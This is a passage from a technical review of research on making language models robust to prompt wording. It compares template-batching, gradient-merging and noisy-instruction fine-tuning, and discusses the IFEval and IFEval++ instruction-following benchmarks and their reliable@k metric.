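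Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that one template per batch works better than all templates in one batch because the opposing gradients are never combined in the same update. But both gradients still change the weights over the course of training. In plain gradient descent, a step with a gradient of 0.5 followed by one with a gradient of −0.2 moves the weight about as far as two steps with the average gradient of 0.15. The optimizer in these experiments, AdamW, rescales its steps according to recent gradients, so the order could make some difference. Another possible explanation is that batches with one template contain more varied inputs. With six templates, a batch of 256 prompts contains only about 43 different inputs if each appears in every template. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

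### Keeping one sign instead of averaging

In the thesis, Sadrieh tries to remove the conflict directly. *Prompt-TIES* adapts TIES, a method for combining separately fine-tuned models, to the gradients of different templates:

1. The program computes one gradient per template, all on the same inputs.
2. In each gradient, it sets the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
3. For each weight, it adds up the remaining values and keeps the sign of the total.
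4. It averages only the values that have this sign and ignores the others.

If two templates give gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, the total is positive, so the method keeps 0.5 instead of the average, 0.15. Sadrieh calls this electing a majority sign, but the sign depends on the size of the gradients, not on how many templates share it. With gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.2, the total is still positive, so the method keeps the positive sign even though two of the three templates have negative gradients.

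*Prompt-DARE* changes only the second step. It sets a random 20% of the entries to zero and divides the rest by 0.8, which keeps each entry's expected value the same. An entry of 0.5 becomes either 0 or 0.625. Both methods must store a gradient for every template, so the thesis uses several graphics cards to fit the gradients in memory.

The table shows the conditional local variance, which leaves out instances that the model gets wrong under every template.

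| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B (LoRA) | Qwen3-8B (LoRA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shuffled | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| One template per batch | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| All templates in one batch | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| PPCL | 0.124 | 0.143 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| CoIN | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
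| Prompt-DARE | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.033 |

Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE both roughly halved the variance on the two fully fine-tuned models. Compared with all shuffled, average ROUGE-L was less than 0.01 lower on Qwen3-0.6B. On Llama3.2-1B, it was 0.02 lower for Prompt-TIES and 0.04 lower for Prompt-DARE. The worst-template scores hardly changed, so the methods made answers to individual questions steadier but did little to improve performance on bad templates.

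The size of the improvement depends on which instances count as correct. At the thesis's ROUGE-L threshold of 0.375, which a partly matching reply can reach, Prompt-TIES has 41% less variance than the "all shuffled" method on Llama3.2-1B. If only instances with at least one perfect score count, the reduction is 21%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from instances that the model never answered exactly.

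Sadrieh also examined the six COPA instances on which the shuffled version of Llama3.2-1B varied most. Across seven templates, that model got 20 of the 42 answers right and Prompt-TIES got 29. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of the six instances, but one of those four answers was wrong. Asked what followed when a couple got engaged, it chose that they took some time apart. Because Sadrieh picked these instances for how much the shuffled model varied on them, almost any other model would probably look steadier.

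The advantage disappeared on the two models trained with LoRA. PPCL had the lowest variance on Llama3.1-8B, and a version trained on a single template had the lowest on Qwen3-8B, at 0.029. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA updates lacking a common coordinate system, a known problem when merging separately trained adapters. This explanation is doubtful here because all the gradients in a batch belong to the same adapter, so their entries correspond. The LoRA models are also the two large ones and had little variance left to remove, so size could be the reason instead. Sadrieh didn't tune the learning rate or the 20% setting for either merging method.

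### Two reports with different advice

Both reports recommend training on several templates, but they disagree about how to arrange them. Sadrieh and Štefánik advise developers to try using one template per batch or shuffling all the templates together before adding a special loss. They find that one template per batch gives the most reliable gains in the worst case. The thesis recommends shuffling all the templates together, because one template per batch worked better only on Llama3.2-1B.

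The paper and the thesis probably disagree because they use different training templates. The paper's simple arrangements use every usable template, while the thesis's main experiment limits every method to templates with matching answers, so that all methods train on the same material as PPCL and CoIN. The table again gives average and worst-template scores.

| Report and training templates | Arrangement | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B |
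| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper, all | One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 |
| Paper, all | All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 |
| Thesis, matching answers | One template per batch | 0.539 / 0.416 | 0.540 / 0.369 |
| Thesis, matching answers | All shuffled | 0.548 / 0.441 | 0.522 / 0.309 |
| Thesis, all | All shuffled | 0.549 / 0.452 | 0.541 / 0.375 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, one template per batch wins with the full set of templates and loses with the reduced set. On Llama3.2-1B, it wins with both.

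The last row shows how unreliable these rankings are. In a side experiment, Sadrieh shuffled the full set of templates and got worst-template scores of 0.452 and 0.375, slightly better than the paper's results with one template per batch. The paper's own run with the full set shuffled scored only 0.406 and 0.310. Some of the difference may come from the test, because the thesis uses one template fewer on each of three test datasets. Still, the two runs of the same method differed by more than most of the methods differ from one another. On the small models, shuffling the templates and using one per batch are both clearly better than using a single template throughout, but it's unclear which of the two is better.

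The results for option ranking, hidden states and output distributions are identical in the two reports. They probably come from the same training runs, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

### Familiar tasks and unseen tasks

These gains look modest next to those of PAFT, which exceeded 80% accuracy on Winogrande with every test prompt. Most of the difference comes from the training data. Winogrande and HellaSwag were unseen in the Sadrieh experiments, whereas Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each dataset.

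The thesis also tests the models on new inputs from the training datasets, to measure the effect of familiarity within a single experiment. The table shows the gap between the best and worst templates.

| Model | Familiar tasks, one template | Familiar tasks, all shuffled | Unseen tasks, one template | Unseen tasks, all shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.202 | 0.070 | 0.255 | 0.196 |
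| Llama3.2-1B | 0.181 | 0.062 | 0.362 | 0.314 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.224 | 0.183 | 0.277 | 0.283 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.236 | 0.220 |

Shuffling several templates reduced the average gap by 54% on familiar tasks but by only 10% on unseen ones. The unseen test includes more varied templates, but even when it uses only templates with matching answers, as the familiar test does, the reduction is 17%.

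Familiar tasks are easier here for two reasons, because the shuffled models were trained on both the tasks and the test templates. PAFT falls between the two conditions, since it was tested on a known task with mostly new prompts. Its results suggest that training on the task matters more than training on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also got only modest gains from paraphrased instructions on held-out tasks. Training on varied phrasings should therefore help a company that fine-tunes a model for one fixed job much more than a developer whose users bring their own tasks.

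### Limits of the comparison

The largest models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters, and they started without instruction tuning. Part of what they learned was to answer in the right format. Llama3.1-8B, for example, scored 0.060 before this training. An instruction-tuned chatbot already has this skill and may gain less.

Most of the test answers are a label or a short phrase, so the results provide little evidence about essays, long explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The templates also contain no typing errors. This matters for CoIN, which helped more with such errors than with paraphrases in its original evaluation.

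Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate separately for every model and loss, but not the weights of the additional losses. They chose PPCL's weight using only the two small models and took CoIN's settings unchanged from the original paper. Better settings might narrow the difference. PPCL and CoIN each represent a family of methods, and the comparison leaves out F2C, soft prompts and preference training. The significance tests resample the test examples, so they don't account for chance differences between training runs.

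### Changes in formatting alone

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) also compares similar remedies, but on prompts that differ only in capitalization, spacing, separators and the style of option labels. It tests eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks with fixed answers. The baseline is each model without fine-tuning, given two solved examples in each prompt.

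Fine-tuning with LoRA on varied formats raised accuracy more than any other method but did little for consistency. Over ten formats, it significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst formats on only one of the eight models, widened it on one and made no clear difference on six. Adding PPCL's consistency loss to LoRA widened the gap and lowered accuracy, which agrees with the results of Sadrieh and Štefánik. The gain in accuracy also depended on the tasks being familiar, since models fine-tuned on about 50,000 short-answer examples from another collection did worse than the baseline.

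This contradicts PAFT less directly than it seems to, because Seleznyov and colleagues did not compare against a model fine-tuned on a single format. Their baseline was also already fairly robust, since the solved examples used the same format as the question and showed the model how to answer.

*Batch calibration*, which involves no training, was the most effective remedy for the small models. It computes the average log-probability of each label over a batch of inputs and subtracts it from the label's log-probability on each input. Suppose a format makes a model favor "yes", with average log-probabilities of −0.2 for "yes" and −2.0 for "no". On one input, the values are −0.5 and −1.0, so the model would normally answer "yes". After the subtraction, they are −0.3 and 1.0, so the answer becomes "no". Batch calibration narrowed the gap significantly on six of the eight models and also raised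 accuracy. But it assumes that the labels are about equally common, and it did worse than the baseline when 90% of the correct answers belonged to one class.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. The average gap between formats was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On some tasks, the gap for the large models still reached 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats lowered the average gap to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Voting doesn't require access to the model's weights or probabilities, but the user pays for several replies to every question.

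## Effects on instruction-following benchmarks

Training a model to be consistent may also change how well it follows instructions in general. It could help the model understand requests in more wordings, but it could also make the model miss details that distinguish similar instructions. Zhao and colleagues' ROUGE gains from instruction augmentation suggest a benefit. However, ROUGE measures overlap with a reference answer, and a response can overlap heavily while still breaking an explicit requirement such as a word limit.

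### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the usual test of such requirements. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one constraint that a short program can check. The 25 kinds of constraint include a minimum number of words, a required or forbidden keyword, a response entirely in capital letters, and output in JSON. The program doesn't otherwise check the content, so if a prompt asks for 400 words about sleep, a response with 400 words about football would pass.

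IFEval scores responses at two levels. If a prompt sets three constraints and the response meets two, the instruction-level score counts two successes out of three, while the prompt-level score counts a failure. Both levels come in a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts a response that passes after the scoring program removes its first line, its last line or the asterisks that mark bold text. This keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that exceeds a word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strict prompt-level measure. GPT-5 now scores 95.9%.

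### Cousin prompts and reliable@k

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, ask whether such high scores hold up when the request changes slightly. They presented the work at ACL in July 2026. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine model-written *cousin prompts* to each IFEval prompt, three of each kind below.

| Prompt | Example | What the program checks |
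| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A blog post about sleeping well, at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
| Rephrasing | The same request in other words | At least 400 words |
| Added distractor | The same request, plus a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed constraint or task | A blog post about sleeping well, around 450 words | Around 450 words |

Some constraints, such as "use JSON", have no number to adjust. In those cases the model changes the task and keeps the constraint.

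GPT-5-mini is then given the grading program's code and rejects cousin prompts that are unclear, impossible to follow or inconsistent with that code. Dong and colleagues tested this checker on prompts with deliberate errors. It caught 898 of the 900 prompts they used to refine it and 2,997 of 3,000 others. They also fixed dozens of the original IFEval prompts, including one that told the model to use no commas but also to repeat, word for word, a request that contained commas.

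The score, reliable@k, is all or nothing. For k related prompts,

$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the responses to all } k \text{ prompts pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reported figure is the average over all test cases. Suppose a model passes ten, ten and nine of the ten prompts in three test cases. It passes 97% of the prompts, but its reliable@10 is 67%.

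### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, always taking the most probable next token. The table shows the most and least reliable model in each group. Its middle columns give reliable@4, which covers the original prompt and three cousin prompts of one kind.

| Model | IFEval | Rephrasing | Distractor | Changed constraint or task | All ten prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
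| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The largest drop, 61.8%, was Qwen3-0.6B's and is relative to its original score. In percentage points, its score fell by 35.8 and GPT-5's by 17.5. Because the original prompt is one of the ten, these point drops give the percentage of test cases in which the model passed the original but failed at least one of the nine cousin prompts. A case counts even if the model failed only one cousin, so GPT-5's figure doesn't mean that it fails 17.5% of cousin prompts.

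Plain rewording explains only part of the drop. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 3.2 points, while the distractors and the changed constraints or tasks each lowered it by more than 11. Cousin prompts with changed constraints or tasks ask for something slightly different, so the right response may change too. For example, a 700-word post satisfies "at least 400 words" but not "around 450 words". IFEval++ therefore tests both whether a model follows small changes in instructions and whether it is stable, and reliable@10 combines the two.

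Dong and colleagues also gave four models each original prompt ten times, with random sampling. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of the prompts, compared with 71.0% when it was given ten related prompts instead. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 53.0% and 34.8%. Small changes to the request therefore cause more failures than random sampling alone, although the smaller model still failed at least one of the ten attempts on 47.0% of the original prompts.

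Models follow some constraints much less consistently than others. Averaged over six strong models, the pass rate for adding a title was 99.1% on single prompts and 96.0% on all ten together. The rate fell from 92.5% to 56.8% for JSON, and from 79.7% to 38.7% for writing only in capitals. The JSON result agrees with what Maiti and Chowdhury found when they reworded a classification prompt.

### Three attempts to raise reliability

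Dong and colleagues first tried to predict which prompts a model would fail to follow, so that a developer could choose better prompts. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a prompt the model follows gets a higher score than one it doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. The model's stated confidence scored 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the prompt's text is according to the model, did no better. A simple classifier that uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt reached 0.76 on both models, which is still too low to rely on.

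They next tried SFT, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 6,600 new cousin prompts with responses from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed the grading program. The model's reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to above 45%. The score declined slightly when they instead trained the model for the same number of steps on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Preference training on the cousin prompts did worse than SFT.

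Of the results here, this one comes closest to testing consistency training on an instruction-following benchmark, and the gain is large. But the training prompts come from the same 541 IFEval prompts as the test, and Dong and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so the model had trained on reworded versions of the test tasks. Fine-tuning on varied templates also helped far more in that setting than on unseen tasks. Dong and colleagues also didn't train on the original prompts alone with responses from the same teacher, so we can't tell how much the cousin prompts contributed beyond the teacher's good answers.

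The third approach leaves the model unchanged and uses more computation on each reply. The model writes several responses, and a program picks one that meets the constraints. Qwen3-4B scored 52.5% with a single response, but with three responses per prompt it exceeded Llama-3.3-70B's 71.0%. Gains levelled off at about 12 responses. Selecting responses this way works well for word counts, which a program can check, but few everyday requests come with such a check. Longer reasoning usually helped as well, most clearly for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

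*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that training on a smaller, carefully selected set of examples improved results on knowledge benchmarks, but that training on the full data gave the best results on IFEval. This is a reason for caution about augmentation methods that keep the size of the training set fixed. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used fewer inputs to make room for more phrasings, which could hurt performance on IFEval more than it did on their own tests.

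*RAIN-Merging* (2026) instead combines the weights of a reasoning model with those of an instruction-tuned one. On 200 IFEval prompts and 600 paraphrases, the reasoning model's accuracy dropped notably under paraphrasing. The merged model was more accurate than the reasoning model on the original prompts, and its accuracy was about the same on the paraphrases as on the originals, with a ratio of 1.01 between the two. A method designed to improve instruction following can therefore also reduce sensitivity to wording, at least on average.

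### Training on damaged instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained models on damaged rather than paraphrased instructions. They either deleted function words such as "the" and "of", or changed about a quarter of an instruction's words by shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling. The inputs and expected outputs stayed the same. They damaged 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructions in a training set of 122,806 examples from three public collections, split evenly among the six methods.

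The models were the base versions of Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) and Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B). The table compares training on clean instructions with training on damaged ones only. Each cell gives the score after clean training, then the score after damaged training. Results for clean test instructions come first, followed by results for a test in which every instruction is damaged. On BIG-bench Hard and GSM8K, the models reasoned step by step.

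| Model | Test instructions | MMLU | BIG-bench Hard | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clean | 74.3 → 74.3 | 66.8 → 66.6 | 80.6 → 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Damaged | 68.9 → 69.2 | 50.6 → 53.8 | 44.6 → 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean | 65.8 → 66.0 | 63.0 → 66.2 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Damaged | 60.7 → 61.2 | 56.5 → 56.8 | 28.1 → 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Clean | 85.8 → 85.8 | 83.8 → 83.6 | 90.0 → 90.2 |
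| Qwen2.5-72B | Damaged | 80.5 → 80.6 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 55.0 → 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Clean | 78.1 → 78.6 | 81.8 → 81.7 | 82.3 → 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Damaged | 71.4 → 72.8 | 70.1 → 70.8 | 47.5 → 48.8 |

Noisy training raised 10 of the 12 scores on damaged test instructions, and the average change across all 12 was a gain of 0.7 points. This gain is small compared with the accuracy lost to damaged instructions, which on MMLU averaged 5.6 points after clean training and 5.2 after noisy training. Only Llama-3.1-70B gained at least 0.7 points on all three damaged tests.

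The largest gain was 3.2 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on BIG-bench Hard. It seems less impressive given that the model scored 54.9 before any fine-tuning. Clean training had made it worse at handling damaged instructions, and noisy training prevented most of that decline. When the same model answered without reasoning first, noisy training lowered its score on the damaged test from 43.2 to 42.1.

Noise in the training instructions made almost no difference to performance on clean instructions. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 3.2 points on BIG-bench Hard. I wouldn't put much weight on it, because the scores show no trend from the least to the most training noise: 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2. Noise also lowered some scores. With half of the training instructions damaged, Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.1 points on clean GSM8K problems.

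After clean training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.6 on GSM8K with no damaged test instructions, 12.6 with a quarter of them damaged, 24.5 with half, 34.6 with three-quarters and 44.6 with all. More damage should not raise scores, but once any instructions are damaged, the scores grow almost in proportion to the damaged share, as if the evaluation had counted the undamaged problems as wrong. The other models show the same pattern, so the partly damaged GSM8K tests are probably unusable.

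In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction of one training collection. On tests with unaltered instructions, Llama-3.1-8B scored no lower on BIG-bench Hard (62.3 against 60.9) or GSM8K (58.0 against 56.0) than after training on intact instructions. The researchers suggest that the model can infer the task largely from the input. If so, these benchmarks are poor measures of how closely a model follows its instructions. The experiment did not include IFEval, which would measure this better.

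### Overlooking a difference that matters

Noisy training can teach a model to ignore real differences between instructions. One of the original instructions in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* calls for a paragraph in "a shorter, easier to understand form". Word replacement changed "shorter" to "new", but the expected output is still the short version. This teaches the model to shorten text when nobody has asked it to. When all instructions are damaged, about 20,000 examples have deleted words and another 20,000 have replaced words. Nobody checked how many of these instructions still call for the same output.

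The damaged tests have the same flaw because they keep the original answers. One question asks which phrase has the correct adjective order. Replacing "correct" with "following" makes the question unanswerable because no order is listed, yet the test marks Llama-3.1-70B's choice wrong. A model therefore gets credit for guessing the original instruction and loses credit for responding to a genuine change.

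IFEval++ is only a partial improvement. The program doesn't check distractors or changes to the task, so a model can ignore either without lowering its score. It does check changed constraints, but one response may satisfy both the original and the changed version. In the sleep example, a post of exactly 450 words passes every prompt. A stricter test would use pairs of constraints that no single response can satisfy, such as "at most 300 words" and "at least 400 words".

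The contrastive method CoIN uses hard negatives to preserve distinctions. These examples keep the instruction and change the input, so they don't directly teach a model to tell two similar instructions apart. Gupta and colleagues measured a related problem, finding that models trained to resist wrong suggestions also resisted correct ones.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure both sides at once, for models that score how well a caption c fits an image I. If s is that score, c′ a paraphrase and c† a caption with the wrong object, color or number, the two main quantities are

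$$E_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|s(I,c) - s(I,c')|\,\right], \qquad E_{\text{sens}} = \mathbb{E}\left[s(I,c) - s(I,c^{\dagger})\right]$$

A caption's score should change little when it is paraphrased and a lot when its meaning changes. Suppose that, for a picture of two red cars, a model scores "two red cars" at 0.30, "a pair of red automobiles" at 0.26 and "two blue cars" at 0.29. The paraphrase changes the score by 0.04 and the wrong color by only 0.01, so the score depends more on wording than on meaning. A model that gives every caption 0.30 is perfect on the first measure but fails the second, because its score never changes with meaning. Researchers could test language models in the same way, using paraphrases of an instruction and small edits that change its meaning.

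A simpler check is to give a model the wrong instruction and see whether its behavior changes. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) applies this check to some of the training methods it tests. It studies OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on ten simulated tasks. The original model depended heavily on the exact wording of the training instruction. Its loss on the correct movements was 0.0002 with that wording and 2.68 with a paraphrase, so the typical probability of a correct step fell from almost 1 to about 0.07.

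Further training replaced some of the instructions with paraphrases from a pool of 210. This is meant to make the model's results consistent across wordings, but a model could also achieve that by ignoring the text and inferring the task from the camera images. Testing with a wrong instruction would reveal this, unlike testing only with paraphrases, because a model that ignores the text would not change its behavior.

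A model could pass this check and still overlook small differences between instructions, such as a changed word limit or a missing "not", because a wrong instruction asks for a different task, which is easier to notice.
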